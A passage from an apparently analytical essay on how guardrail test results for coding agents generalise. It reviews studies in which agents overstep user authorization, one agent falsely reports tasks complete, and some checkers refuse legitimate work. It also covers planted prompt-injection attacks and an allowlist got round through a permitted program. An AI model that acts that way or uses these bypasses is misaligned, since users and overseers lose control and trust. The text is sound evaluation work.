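A new dataset changes the prompts that a guardrail receives, while a new project or model changes the work around the guardrail and the mistakes it has to catch. A test in one project with one model can't show how much the result depends on that project or that model.

### Why many sessions count as one project

Sessions in the same project share files, tools, habits and usually a programmer. If the project deletes files through its own clean-up script and a command check doesn't recognise that script, the check will miss the deletion in session 1 and again in session 200. The later misses add almost no evidence about how the check would perform in other projects.

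Statisticians call a group of related cases a cluster. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that if all the cases in a cluster come out the same way, the whole cluster counts as one observation. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the usual formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, and allowing for the clusters raised it to 1.34.

No formula can correct for having only one cluster per condition. *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design* (Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues, 2023) criticised a Thai trial of a therapy for older people with depression. The 41 patients who received the therapy all came from one hospital, and the 41 who didn't all came from another, so any difference between the hospitals could explain the result. A builder who compares one project that uses a guardrail with another that doesn't makes the same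 mistake. Running the same project with and without the guardrail avoids this problem, but the result still applies only to that project.

A simple model separates the parts of a measured catch rate:

$$\text{measured rate} = \mu + P + M + e$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rate over all the projects and models that the claim covers, $P$ is the amount by which this project raises or lowers the rate, $M$ is the same for this model, and $e$ is chance. More incidents shrink $e$ but don't change $P$ or $M$. A measured 80% could come from a guardrail that averages 70%, if the project adds 6 points and the model adds 4, or from one that averages 90%, if the project takes away 10. The data can't distinguish these cases, because $P$ and $M$ have the same value in every incident.

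### The error on an 80% catch rate

Suppose a guardrail catches 320 of 400 incidents in one project, or 80%. The usual standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/400}$, or 2 points, which is correct for that project. Suppose also that true catch rates vary between projects with a standard deviation $\sigma_P$ of 15 points. For $J$ projects with $n$ incidents each, the standard error as an estimate for projects in general is roughly

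$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_P^2}{J} + \frac{p(1-p)}{Jn}}$$

For the single project this is $\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.02^2}$, or about 15 points. Spreading the same 400 incidents over more projects reduces it quickly:

| Projects | Incidents in each | Standard error for projects in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 15 points |
| 1 | 4,000 | 15 points |
| 10 | 40 | 5 points |
| 40 | 10 | 3 points |
| 400 | 1 | 2 points |

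The 400 incidents from one project provide about as much information as 7 incidents from 7 different projects. Survey statisticians call the ratio of these two numbers the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula for it, $1 + \rho(n-1)$, where $\rho$ is the share of the total variation that lies between clusters. Here $\rho$ is $0.0225/0.16$, or 0.14, and the design effect is 57.

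A builder with one project can't estimate the 15-point spread across projects, so the true error is both large and unknown. Ten projects give only a rough estimate. If the measured spread is 15 points, the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 27. *GYROval* also cites a rule of thumb that the usual corrections for clustering underestimate the error when there are fewer than about 50 clusters.

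Even with an exact average, a new user wouldn't know what catch rate to expect on their own project. If catch rates follow a bell curve around 80% with a standard deviation of 15 points, about one project in six has a rate below 65%.

Testing on more projects does not reduce the error from using only one model. If rates also vary between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, testing ten projects on one model leaves an error of about 11 points, most of it from the model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in tests of agents' capabilities. The researchers analysed about 30,000 runs on 22 benchmarks and scored how reliably each benchmark ranked the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the benchmarks they examined closely used only two or three harnesses. Adding infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability by at most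 about 0.10, because the ranking depended on the harness.

The same data gave very reliable rankings of fixed combinations of model and harness, with scores from 0.94 to 0.99. A narrow test can therefore be excellent evidence for someone who uses the exact combination it covered.

### Changing the agent

The rule file in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cut Codex CLI's score by nearly a third but lowered the other three agents' scores by less than 2.5 points each. A builder who had tested the file only on Claude Code would have found it harmless. The effect also varied by project. Codex CLI's score fell in 6 of 12 repositories and stayed the same in the other 6. The damage came from a rule that payments and other requests a program may send twice must carry a key, so that a repeat would not take effect again. Codex CLI applied the rule to requests the task hadn't mentioned, and in 11 of 36 steps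 it reported the task complete while failing more than half of the hidden tests.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* also tested a coded gate that blocked forbidden requests, such as calls to a web address the project's documents marked as off limits. Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked every attempt. All five attempts came from the agent OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model. Claude Code and Codex CLI made none in a combined 60 steps, so a test on either of them alone would have given the gate nothing to block. Each agent ran a different model, so the study can't show whether OpenCode or the DeepSeek model was responsible.

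In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed that ambiguity by running one model, GLM-5.2, in six coding agents. They planted attacks in 23 programming tasks, switched the agents' built-in security settings on and off, and ran each combination ten times. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded with and without three of the settings. A command allowlist permits only listed commands, a path restriction limits the folders an agent can use, and network isolation cuts off outside connections.

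| Agent | Command allowlist | Path restriction | Network isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 95.0% → 80.0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Claude Code | 100% → 23.3% | 97.5% → 97.5% | 100% → 0% |
| Gemini CLI | 100% → 41.7% | 95.0% (always on) | 25.0% → 0% |
| gptme | 100% → 95.0% | 90.0% → 0% | 17.5% → 5.0% |
| Qwen Code | 93.3% → 18.3% | 92.5% → 90.0% | 50.0% → 0% |
| GitHub Copilot | 100% → 41.7% | 90.0% (always on) | 50.0% → 0% |

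The path restriction cut attack success by an average of 48 points in the four agents that let users switch it off. That average combines two agents that were fully protected with two that had almost no protection.

Some of this variation arises because each company writes its own code for the settings. Codex CLI's path restriction, for example, limits where the agent can write but still lets it read most files. The table therefore compares six versions of each guardrail as well as six settings. Each percentage also comes from only two to four tasks. Running one task ten times makes the result for that task more precise but does not increase the number of tasks tested. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, similarly warns that agreement between repeated runs supports conclusions only about the prompt and model in those runs. Zhu and colleagues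 acknowledge that other models might give different results.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, varied both the agent and the model. They gave agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder, and counted the runs in which the agent did something the user hadn't authorized, such as deleting the only copy of some passwords. The rates over 500 test scenarios were:

| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
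|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about twice as often as GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, but less than half as often in Codex CLI. A formula that adds one effect for the agent and one for the model would predict these rates badly, so it needs another term for the combination. False alarms dominate when dangerous actions are rare, so the same permission checker would also look much worse in OpenHands with Sonnet 4.6 than in Claude Code.

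The exact rates are less certain than they look. Qu and colleagues treated all runs as independent, although the 500 scenarios are variations on 24 types. In a hand-checked sample, about a quarter of the runs flagged as overstepping were false alarms, all from one type.

The effect of a change of setting can depend on both the setting and the model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on safety questions, both directly and in three harnesses, and collected 60,112 scored answers. Two of the harnesses lowered the average safety score by less than one point. The third, which split each question into parts for separate calls to the model, lowered it by 7.3 points, but its effect varied between models. On the same questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by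 18.8. Gringras attributes much of the third harness's effect to the test format, because splitting the questions usually removed the multiple-choice options.

### Changing the wording or the context

Small changes to a task can also alter a result. Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 76 scenarios, identical except that one stated what the agent had permission to do. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never overstepped when given the statement, but it overstepped in 13 of the 76 scenarios (17.1%) without it. Removing the statement also raised the rate for the other two models, from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax M2.7.

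A builder who recreates an old accident knows which action was off limits and may well say so in the task. The agent then avoids that action, and the guardrail has nothing to block. Real users rarely list everything an agent must leave alone.

The size of this effect did not generalize either. When Qu and colleagues also randomly varied other features of the scenarios, such as request style and the number of distracting files, removing the permission statement raised GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 points. They describe the 76 scenarios as a sensitive group and the larger figures as an upper limit. Even within that group, MiniMax M2.7's figure fell from 21.1% to 6.6% in a repeat with a different random seed.

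Classifiers are sensitive to context too. Many chatbots look up documents related to a question and add them to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrails on 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages. The passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, from 3% for the least affected guardrail to 24% for Llama Guard 4. 72% of the changes were from right to wrong, and the average miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. A single passage was enough to cause most of the changes.

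On harmless requests, the added Wikipedia passages changed about 14% of verdicts, but two thirds of those changes were corrections. The passages seem to have pushed the guardrails towards "safe", which increased misses and reduced false blocks. A builder who tested only harmless requests would have concluded that the passages helped.

When the guardrails checked answers instead of requests, their stability depended on which model had written the answer. Answers from Google's Gemma 7B produced the fewest changed verdicts in Llama Guard 2 and 4, but the most in GPT-oss-20B. Replacing the chatbot's model can therefore change how well the same guardrail works.

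Developers can avoid part of this problem by sending the guardrail only the user's request, which She and colleagues treat as the normal arrangement. This doesn't work if the guardrail also has to check the documents for hidden instructions. Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents only modestly reduced the number of changed verdicts, and for four of the five input guardrails, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse.

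### Reasoning from how a guardrail works

People can sometimes tell without testing that a guardrail will behave the same way elsewhere. A coded check that rejects a particular command will reject it in any project and with any model, because the code depends on neither. The gate in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* stopped all 11 forbidden requests in those five steps, and we can expect it to stop a twelfth to the same address without testing it in a second project.

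This argument works only if every route to the harmful action passes through the check. In one of Zhu and colleagues' runs, Qwen Code's allowlist rejected a planted program, and the agent then ran it through a permitted program. Network isolation has fewer gaps because data can't leave the computer without a connection. It reduced attack success to zero in five agents and to 5% in the sixth, the most consistent result in the table.

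The argument also doesn't show how much harm the check prevents. Suppose agents in one project attempt a dangerous deletion in 20 of every 1,000 sessions, and 90% of the attempts use a command that the check recognises. The check stops 18 deletions per 1,000 sessions. In another project, agents attempt a deletion in only 2 of every 1,000 sessions, mostly through the project's own script, and the check recognises 30% of the attempts. The same code then stops only 0.6 deletions per 1,000 sessions. A new model can change both how often agents attempt deletions and what share the check recognises, as the replays of old failures on newer models suggested.

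False blocks also depend on the setting. Zhu and colleagues tested what happened when users marked a project as untrusted, which limits the instructions and programs an agent will accept from it. Four agents still completed all the legitimate work, but Gemini CLI refused to start in all 40 runs and completed none.

A user who knows the mechanism can at least work out what to measure. Network isolation reduced the share of legitimate work that agents completed from 90.9% to 66.4%, and 161 of the 162 additional failures involved work that needed a connection. On work that didn't need one, agents passed 437 of 480 checks without isolation and 436 with it. A team can therefore estimate how much work it would lose by counting the jobs that need the network, without repeating the benchmark.

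Much less of this reasoning is possible with rule files and classifiers, because their effect depends on how a model interprets text. Nobody could have predicted from the rule about repeated requests that one agent in four would apply it so widely. She and colleagues offer two possible reasons why harmless documents push verdicts towards "safe": the guardrails may associate informative text with safety, or they may default to "safe" when a longer prompt makes them uncertain. The researchers didn't test which is right, so a builder whose chatbot retrieves medical records or program code instead of Wikipedia articles would have to repeat the experiment.

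## Automatic approval in coding agents, tested by its builder and by outsiders

Claude Code's auto mode is one of the few guardrails that several different groups have tested. In 2026 Anthropic published two rounds of results, the second partly from outside firms, and two groups of academic researchers ran their own tests. Auto mode missed 5.7% of the dangerous actions in one test and 81% in another. The product changed during the year, but the testers' disagreement about what counts as a dangerous action matters more.

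### How auto mode decides which actions run

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes an action can take. Read-only actions, such as searching files, run immediately, as do actions that match the user's permission rules, unless a rule is so broad that it would allow almost any command. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them later in the version history. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a language model that judges whether the user authorized the action.

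The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage outputs only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the same material and can approve the action. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. This keeps the agent, or an instruction hidden in a web page, from influencing the classifier with arguments for approval. Without those inputs, the classifier may also lack the information to determine who owns the job that the agent is about to cancel.

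When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the work. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### 52 incidents from Anthropic's own staff

Anthropic published its first results in March 2026, using three sets of cases:

| | Internal calls wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Real incidents missed (of 52) | Artificial data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
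|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false blocks, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

The false-block rate comes from a large sample of real work, so chance hardly affects it. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 10,000 calls were file reads and edits that skip the classifier, so the rate could be higher among the actions the classifier evaluates. Even a 0.4% rate makes most blocks wrong when dangerous actions are rare enough. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, only about one block in six is correct. Anthropic argues that this is tolerable for users because the agent usually needs only one retry after a false block.

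The miss rate is much less certain. It represents about 9 of the 52 incidents, with a 95% Wilson interval of 9% to 30%. The incidents all came from one company, from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these 52 incidents, which probably makes the result look better than it would on new ones. An action that the first stage approves never reaches the second, so the tuning affects the final 17% as well. Anthropic used the same incidents to compare designs, and found that the classifier did worse when it also received the agent's explanations and the results of the agent's commands.

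The article explains that in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had allowed the action. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. The article also says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. Such caveats are easily lost when results are repeated. A later Anthropic engineering post says that auto mode "catches roughly 83% of overeager behaviors before they execute", but that sentence doesn't mention that the figure comes from 52 incidents among the company's own staff.

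### 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first outside test, appeared in April. It introduced AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 tasks in which a user makes a reasonable but vague request. The agent has to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files. Each of these four task types has 32 versions, which vary in how explicit the command is, how precisely it identifies the target and how much is at stake. An answer key lists the items that the agent may change. Some of the forbidden items have names very similar to the permitted ones, or belong to a colleague.

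Ji and colleagues ran each task once in auto mode, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something:

| Route | Out-of-scope actions | Of these, allowed | Authorized actions | Of these, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skip it | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

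The overall miss rate was 81%, with a 95% interval of 74% to 87%. Ji and colleagues calculated the interval to account for related actions within a task. But they tested only four kinds of work, so the interval can't show how the rate would change with other kinds. Deleting stored files produced 78 of the 115 misses, and the miss rate falls to 64% when that kind of work is excluded.

Much of the trouble with stored files came from the 36.8% of actions that never reached the classifier. The benchmark simulated each service with a file in the project folder that listed the service's contents. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited the list, and auto mode allowed the edit like any other change to a project file. Editing a local list would usually delete nothing from a real storage service. Ji and colleagues argue that the gap is real anyway, because many teams control their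 servers through settings files in the project. In late November, edits in the working folder still skipped the classifier, except for certain protected files, according to the *permission modes* page of Anthropic's product documentation.

Ji and colleagues also ran the tasks with no permission checks. The agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely without auto mode and 42 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

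### Who decided what was out of scope

The 81% miss rate depends on how the actions were labeled. Ji and colleagues set the correct answers by a fixed rule, under which an agent may act on an item if it matches the ticket number, owner and environment in question. Another model, Claude Opus, then compared each action with those answers. A person checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44. Reversing the other six would have changed the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

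This check shows that the model applied the key fairly reliably, but not that the key matched the requests. In one set of wordings, the user asks the agent to cancel "my" stale jobs in a range of tickets. The vaguest wording says only "the stale jobs", but the key still permits canceling only the user's own. A human assistant could reasonably read that request as covering everyone's jobs, and the benchmark would count canceling other people's jobs as a violation.

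The classifier blocked 29.7% of the out-of-scope actions it judged and 31.9% of the authorized ones, so it did no better than blocking 30% of actions at random. Either it is very poor at judging authorization, or the difference between the two groups depended on information it didn't have.

### Why 17% and 81% answer different questions

Anthropic measured how often auto mode allows the kind of overstepping that its employees notice in their daily work. Ji and colleagues measured how often it allows actions that their key does not permit when a request is vague and the forbidden items are right next to the permitted ones. They warn against comparing the two figures directly and say their result does not show a flaw in Anthropic's measurement.

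Neither figure is the miss rate that an ordinary user should expect. Even if both were exactly right, the user would have to know what share $w$ of their agent's dangerous actions resembles the benchmark:

$$\text{miss rate} = 0.17\,(1-w) + 0.81\,w$$

The rate would be 23% if the share were one in ten, and 49% if it were half. Nobody has measured the share, but it is probably much lower for a programmer who mostly works alone in one repository than for an administrator who cleans up a cluster that fifty people use.

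### People against auto mode

In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code users and published new evidence. It argued that auto mode should be compared with how people respond to Claude Code's permission requests, 97% of which they approve.

To measure how well people review, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment, knowing that someone was evaluating them but not on what. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic gives enough figures to reconstruct how the testers' decisions compared with those of auto mode on the same commands:

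| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. This comparison has a proper human baseline, which few builders provide, and the gap is far too large to be chance. As the testers tired of the requests, the share of dangerous commands they refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

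The result is weaker as an estimate of auto mode's own catch rate. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so the 1,053 cases may include only a few distinct ones. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", whereas the misses in March mostly involved uncertain consent. The study gives no false-block rate, though the March figures make it unlikely that auto mode won by blocking nearly everything.

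The testers may not represent people doing their own work. They may have been less careful because they had no project of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew someone was watching. The comparison is also with typical approval rather than careful review, and Anthropic still advises users to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands run.

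### Flagged sessions and prevented accidents

Anthropic also looked at sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June. A model graded each one for how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

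These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they can't show which mode is riskier overall. Suppose the system flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions. The same percentages would then mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions. Auto mode could plausibly have a higher flagging rate, because an attempt it blocks may look alarming enough to flag even though it did no damage. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates or the number of sessions.

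Users also choose their own mode. Some may switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends. Manual sessions would then contain more serious accidents even if both modes were equally safe. A fair test would assign the mode at random.

The article also describes three accidents that auto mode prevented inside Anthropic. In one, the agent was about to kill processes across about 2,000 containers and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. These cases show that auto mode can stop serious mistakes in real work. But Anthropic chose them because they were successes, and the article doesn't describe any accidents that auto mode failed to prevent.

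At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But at a false-block rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block. False blocks alone could therefore explain the Gusto figure, even if auto mode stopped nothing dangerous there.

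### Attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen

Two outside firms tested auto mode against deliberate attacks, and Anthropic reported their results in the same article. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the repository, and Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic had never received.

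The improved classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. This is good evidence that Anthropic had fixed more than the specific examples it was shown. The headline drop in the miss rate, from 12% to 7%, is weaker evidence because it combines the withheld attacks with the ones Anthropic had used to improve the classifier. If the miss rate on the withheld attacks also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8%.

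Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. It also doesn't report whether the improved classifier blocked more legitimate actions. It does warn that the 7% applies only to these artificial attacks, not to real use.

Trajectory Labs, the other firm, tested 72 prompt injections that it had kept from Anthropic, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts are independent, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true success rate at 3/720, or about 0.4%. But if all ten attempts at an injection always have the same result, there are only 72 independent cases, and the limit is about 4%.

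Without auto mode, the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average. That rate is consistent with two successes in 2,160 attempts, if each of the three models faced all 720. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to stop, and the difference between two successes without it and none with it could easily be chance. The test shows that these models resisted these attacks with or without auto mode.

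The same test gives much better evidence that a competitor's guardrail works. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex without a checker, 137 of 720 attacks succeeded against it, compared with 42 when Codex's Auto-review was switched on. Even with Auto-review, Codex users were still less protected than Claude Code users. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the result.

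Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were new to every model in the test. Nobody had adapted them to get past auto mode, though a real attacker might. Willison asked for more independent confirmation before he would believe Anthropic had solved the problem. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, a researcher later reported a successful attack on Claude Code that was not among those tested.

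### Three products and an unstated rule

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, returned to AmPermBench. They ran its 128 tasks on Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code and recorded every action that the agents submitted to their permission checkers. They labelled the actions with a program that applied the answer key, without a model as judge. Later they sent the same recorded actions through the checkers again, first with the original requests and then with one added sentence that stated what the user had authorized:

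| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions | 24 | 84 | 35 |
| Missed during the tasks | 54% | 93% | 80% |
| Authorized actions blocked during the tasks | 37% | 10% | 31% |
| Missed on recheck, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Missed on recheck, scope stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| Authorized actions blocked on recheck, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
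| Authorized actions blocked on recheck, scope stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Claude Code's 54% isn't comparable with the 81% from April, because Yang and colleagues counted only actions that reached the checker. The April rate for such actions was 70.3%. Both the agent and the classifier had also moved to newer models. The sample was small, too: the checker missed 13 of only 24 actions. When Yang and colleagues put the same 24 actions through the same checker twice more, it missed 10 and then 16.

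Users also care how often the agent proposes something out of scope. Codex's agent did so far more often than Claude Code's. As a result, 54 of the 128 tasks ended with an out-of-scope change in Codex, compared with 24 in Qwen Code and 13 in Claude Code.

The checkers again blocked out-of-scope actions about as often as authorized ones. Yang and colleagues found that this was because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the output of the agent's earlier commands. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying whose. The answer key allowed only the user's own files to be deleted, so deleting a colleague's counted as out of scope and approving the deletion counted as a miss.

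Outsiders can therefore mislabel what their tests measure, just as builders can. Ji and colleagues had no stake in auto mode's success, but their "miss rate" largely measured whether a checker could guess a rule that only the benchmark's designers knew. Others could find this problem because Ji and colleagues published their prompts and answer key.

The checkers did make some mistakes. A cautious assistant who wasn't sure whose files to delete would ask, and auto mode's documented rules are similarly cautious. By default, they block commands on a shared cluster that affect more than the resource the user named, such as one that also affects other people's jobs. Under this strict policy, approving the deletion of a colleague's files is a real miss. But the agent would also have to check before deleting the user's own files if the user hadn't named them, so many of the benchmark's "false blocks"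 would be correct. Under a lenient policy, where a vague request covers everything it could reasonably mean, the false blocks would be real errors, but many of the misses would not be. The answer key takes a sensible position between the two that nobody had told the checkers to apply. It lets the agent act on the user's own items but not on other people's.

Better scoring doesn't settle such a disagreement. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 69 kinds of task, replaced the model judge with programs that check what the agent changed. Repeating the scoring gives the same labels, but the designers still decide which target the user meant.

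### What changed when the rules were explicit

For one task, the short added sentence allowed the agent to delete only files in the development area that belonged to the user "alex" and the project "auth". With the rules in the request, misses on the same recorded actions fell to between 8% and 26%. False blocks also fell, whereas a checker that had only become more cautious would have blocked more permitted actions too. According to the abstract, these miss rates cover the 132 actions that broke unstated rules, but the counts in the results add up to all 143.

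Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the answer key, so the rates show how well a checker can do when it has exactly the rules it will be graded on. The study didn't test checkers with the incomplete or incorrect rules that real users would write.

The remaining misses are better evidence of faults in the checkers. Claude Code's and Qwen Code's checkers don't receive the results of earlier commands, so when an agent cancels a job by its number, they may be unable to determine who owns it. Yang and colleagues tested this with a separate checking procedure that they could run on nine models. With the rules stated, it missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations, and adding the earlier results cut this to 4%. Withholding those results helps protect auto mode against hidden instructions, but it has a drawback that the March test, with its 52 incidents, could not measure. Codex had a different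 fault. In one run, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, and it approved 16 of them, mostly on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

Switching to a stronger model did not fix the problem. With the original requests, Codex's checker missed 77 of 84 actions on its usual model and 82 on a stronger one. Claude Code's checker went from 10 misses in 24 to 1 with Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 had refused all 197 requests for second-stage reasoning, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

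Stating the rules helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each product with the added sentence, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action. Qu and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they told Claude Code what it was allowed to do. In the reruns by Yang and colleagues, the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% in Claude Code and from 34% to 99% in Codex. It reached only 49% in Qwen Code, partly because its checker kept denying the agent's attempts to write notes to a memory file. These reruns can't provide a miss rate for any of the checkers, since there were no out-of-scope actions to catch.

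## What retests found in software engineering, machine learning and medicine

Outsiders have tested Claude Code's auto mode for less than a year, and most guardrails have no record of outside testing. In some older fields, researchers have spent more than a decade retesting other people's prediction tools on new data. The tools often did much worse than their builders had reported, but some held up, and one maker replaced its tool with a better version after outsiders criticized it.

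### Defect predictors moved to another project

Companies use defect predictors, the programs behind the dispute over researcher bias, to decide which files to test most carefully. A predictor learns from a project's past bugs, so a new project has to borrow one trained elsewhere. *Cross-project defect prediction* describes a 2009 experiment in which Zimmermann and four other researchers tried this with 12 systems, including Firefox, Internet Explorer and several other Microsoft products. They trained a predictor on one system and tested it on another, across 622 pairings of datasets. A pairing succeeded if accuracy, precision (the share of flagged files that had bugs) and recall (the share of buggy files that the predictor flagged) were all above 75%. Only 21 pairings, or 3.4%, succeeded.

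That figure is less bad than it sounds, because many predictors miss the same threshold even when they are tested on the project they were built from. Zimmermann also lists six predictors that an earlier study had tested within the same project, and only two of them had both precision and recall above 75%.

The failures were also hard to foresee. Firefox and Internet Explorer are both web browsers, and a predictor trained on Firefox found 88% of the buggy files in Internet Explorer, with a precision of 76%. But a predictor trained on Internet Explorer found only 4% of the buggy files in Firefox. Across all the pairings, training and testing on the same kind of software raised accuracy but did not significantly change precision or recall.

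Researchers then proposed many methods for adapting defect predictors to new projects. In *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches*, Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski reran 24 of these methods, published between 2008 and 2015, on five collections of data. The predictions seldom reached 75% on precision, recall and accuracy at once. Only six methods did better than simply training an ordinary predictor on the pooled data from all the other projects, and seventeen did worse.

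The best method, which standardizes the measurements, ranked slightly above a predictor trained on the target project, but the ranking averages four scores. On AUC alone, the predictor trained on other projects did worse in at least three of the five collections, scoring 0.77 against 0.79, 0.68 against 0.86, and 0.74 against 0.83.

These rankings come from *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"* (2017), because the original ones were wrong. Yuming Zhou of Nanjing University noticed that one method had a better average score than another but a worse rank. Zhou checked the published raw data and told the researchers, who found that they had misunderstood what a statistics function returned. Outside retests can contain mistakes too, and Zhou could trace this one only because the data were public.

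In *Revisiting Process versus Product Metrics*, Majumder, Mody and Menzies (2020) used 722,471 code changes from 700 GitHub projects to recheck conclusions from small studies about which measurements predict software defects. Some of those conclusions still held.

### Program repair and vulnerability detection

Program-repair tools try to fix bugs automatically, and researchers had tested many of the Java ones on a single collection of bugs called Defects4J. In *Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools* (2019), Thomas Durieux and colleagues ran 11 tools on all 2,141 bugs in five collections covering 130 projects. The tools fixed some bugs in collections that their builders had not used, but all 11 did better on Defects4J, and the paper concluded that they overfit it.

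Another possible reason, besides tuning, is how Defects4J was built. Its makers altered the faulty programs to isolate each bug fix from unrelated changes, which may have made the bugs easier to repair. Durieux and colleagues list this as a hypothesis for others to test. If it is right, the tools' scores would have been too high even if nobody had tuned the tools to the collection.

Retests of vulnerability detectors, which look for security flaws in code, found larger drops in performance. In *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tested leading detectors under realistic conditions and found that their performance fell by more than 50%. They blamed duplicates in the data, an unrealistic share of vulnerable code, and models that treated code as little more than a string of words.

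Two of the same researchers took part in a second retest four years later. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul. A model with an F1 score of 68.26% on BigVul, a popular older dataset, scored 3.09% on PrimeVul. Only about 3% of the functions in PrimeVul are vulnerable, which lowers F1 scores, but a detector that flagged every function would still score about 5.7%, higher than the model.

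Ding and colleagues traced the high scores on older datasets to faults in the data:

| Dataset | "Vulnerable" labels that were correct | Vulnerable test functions also in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25% | 12.7% |
| CVEFixes | 51.7% | 18.9% |
| CodeXGLUE | 24% | 0.6% |
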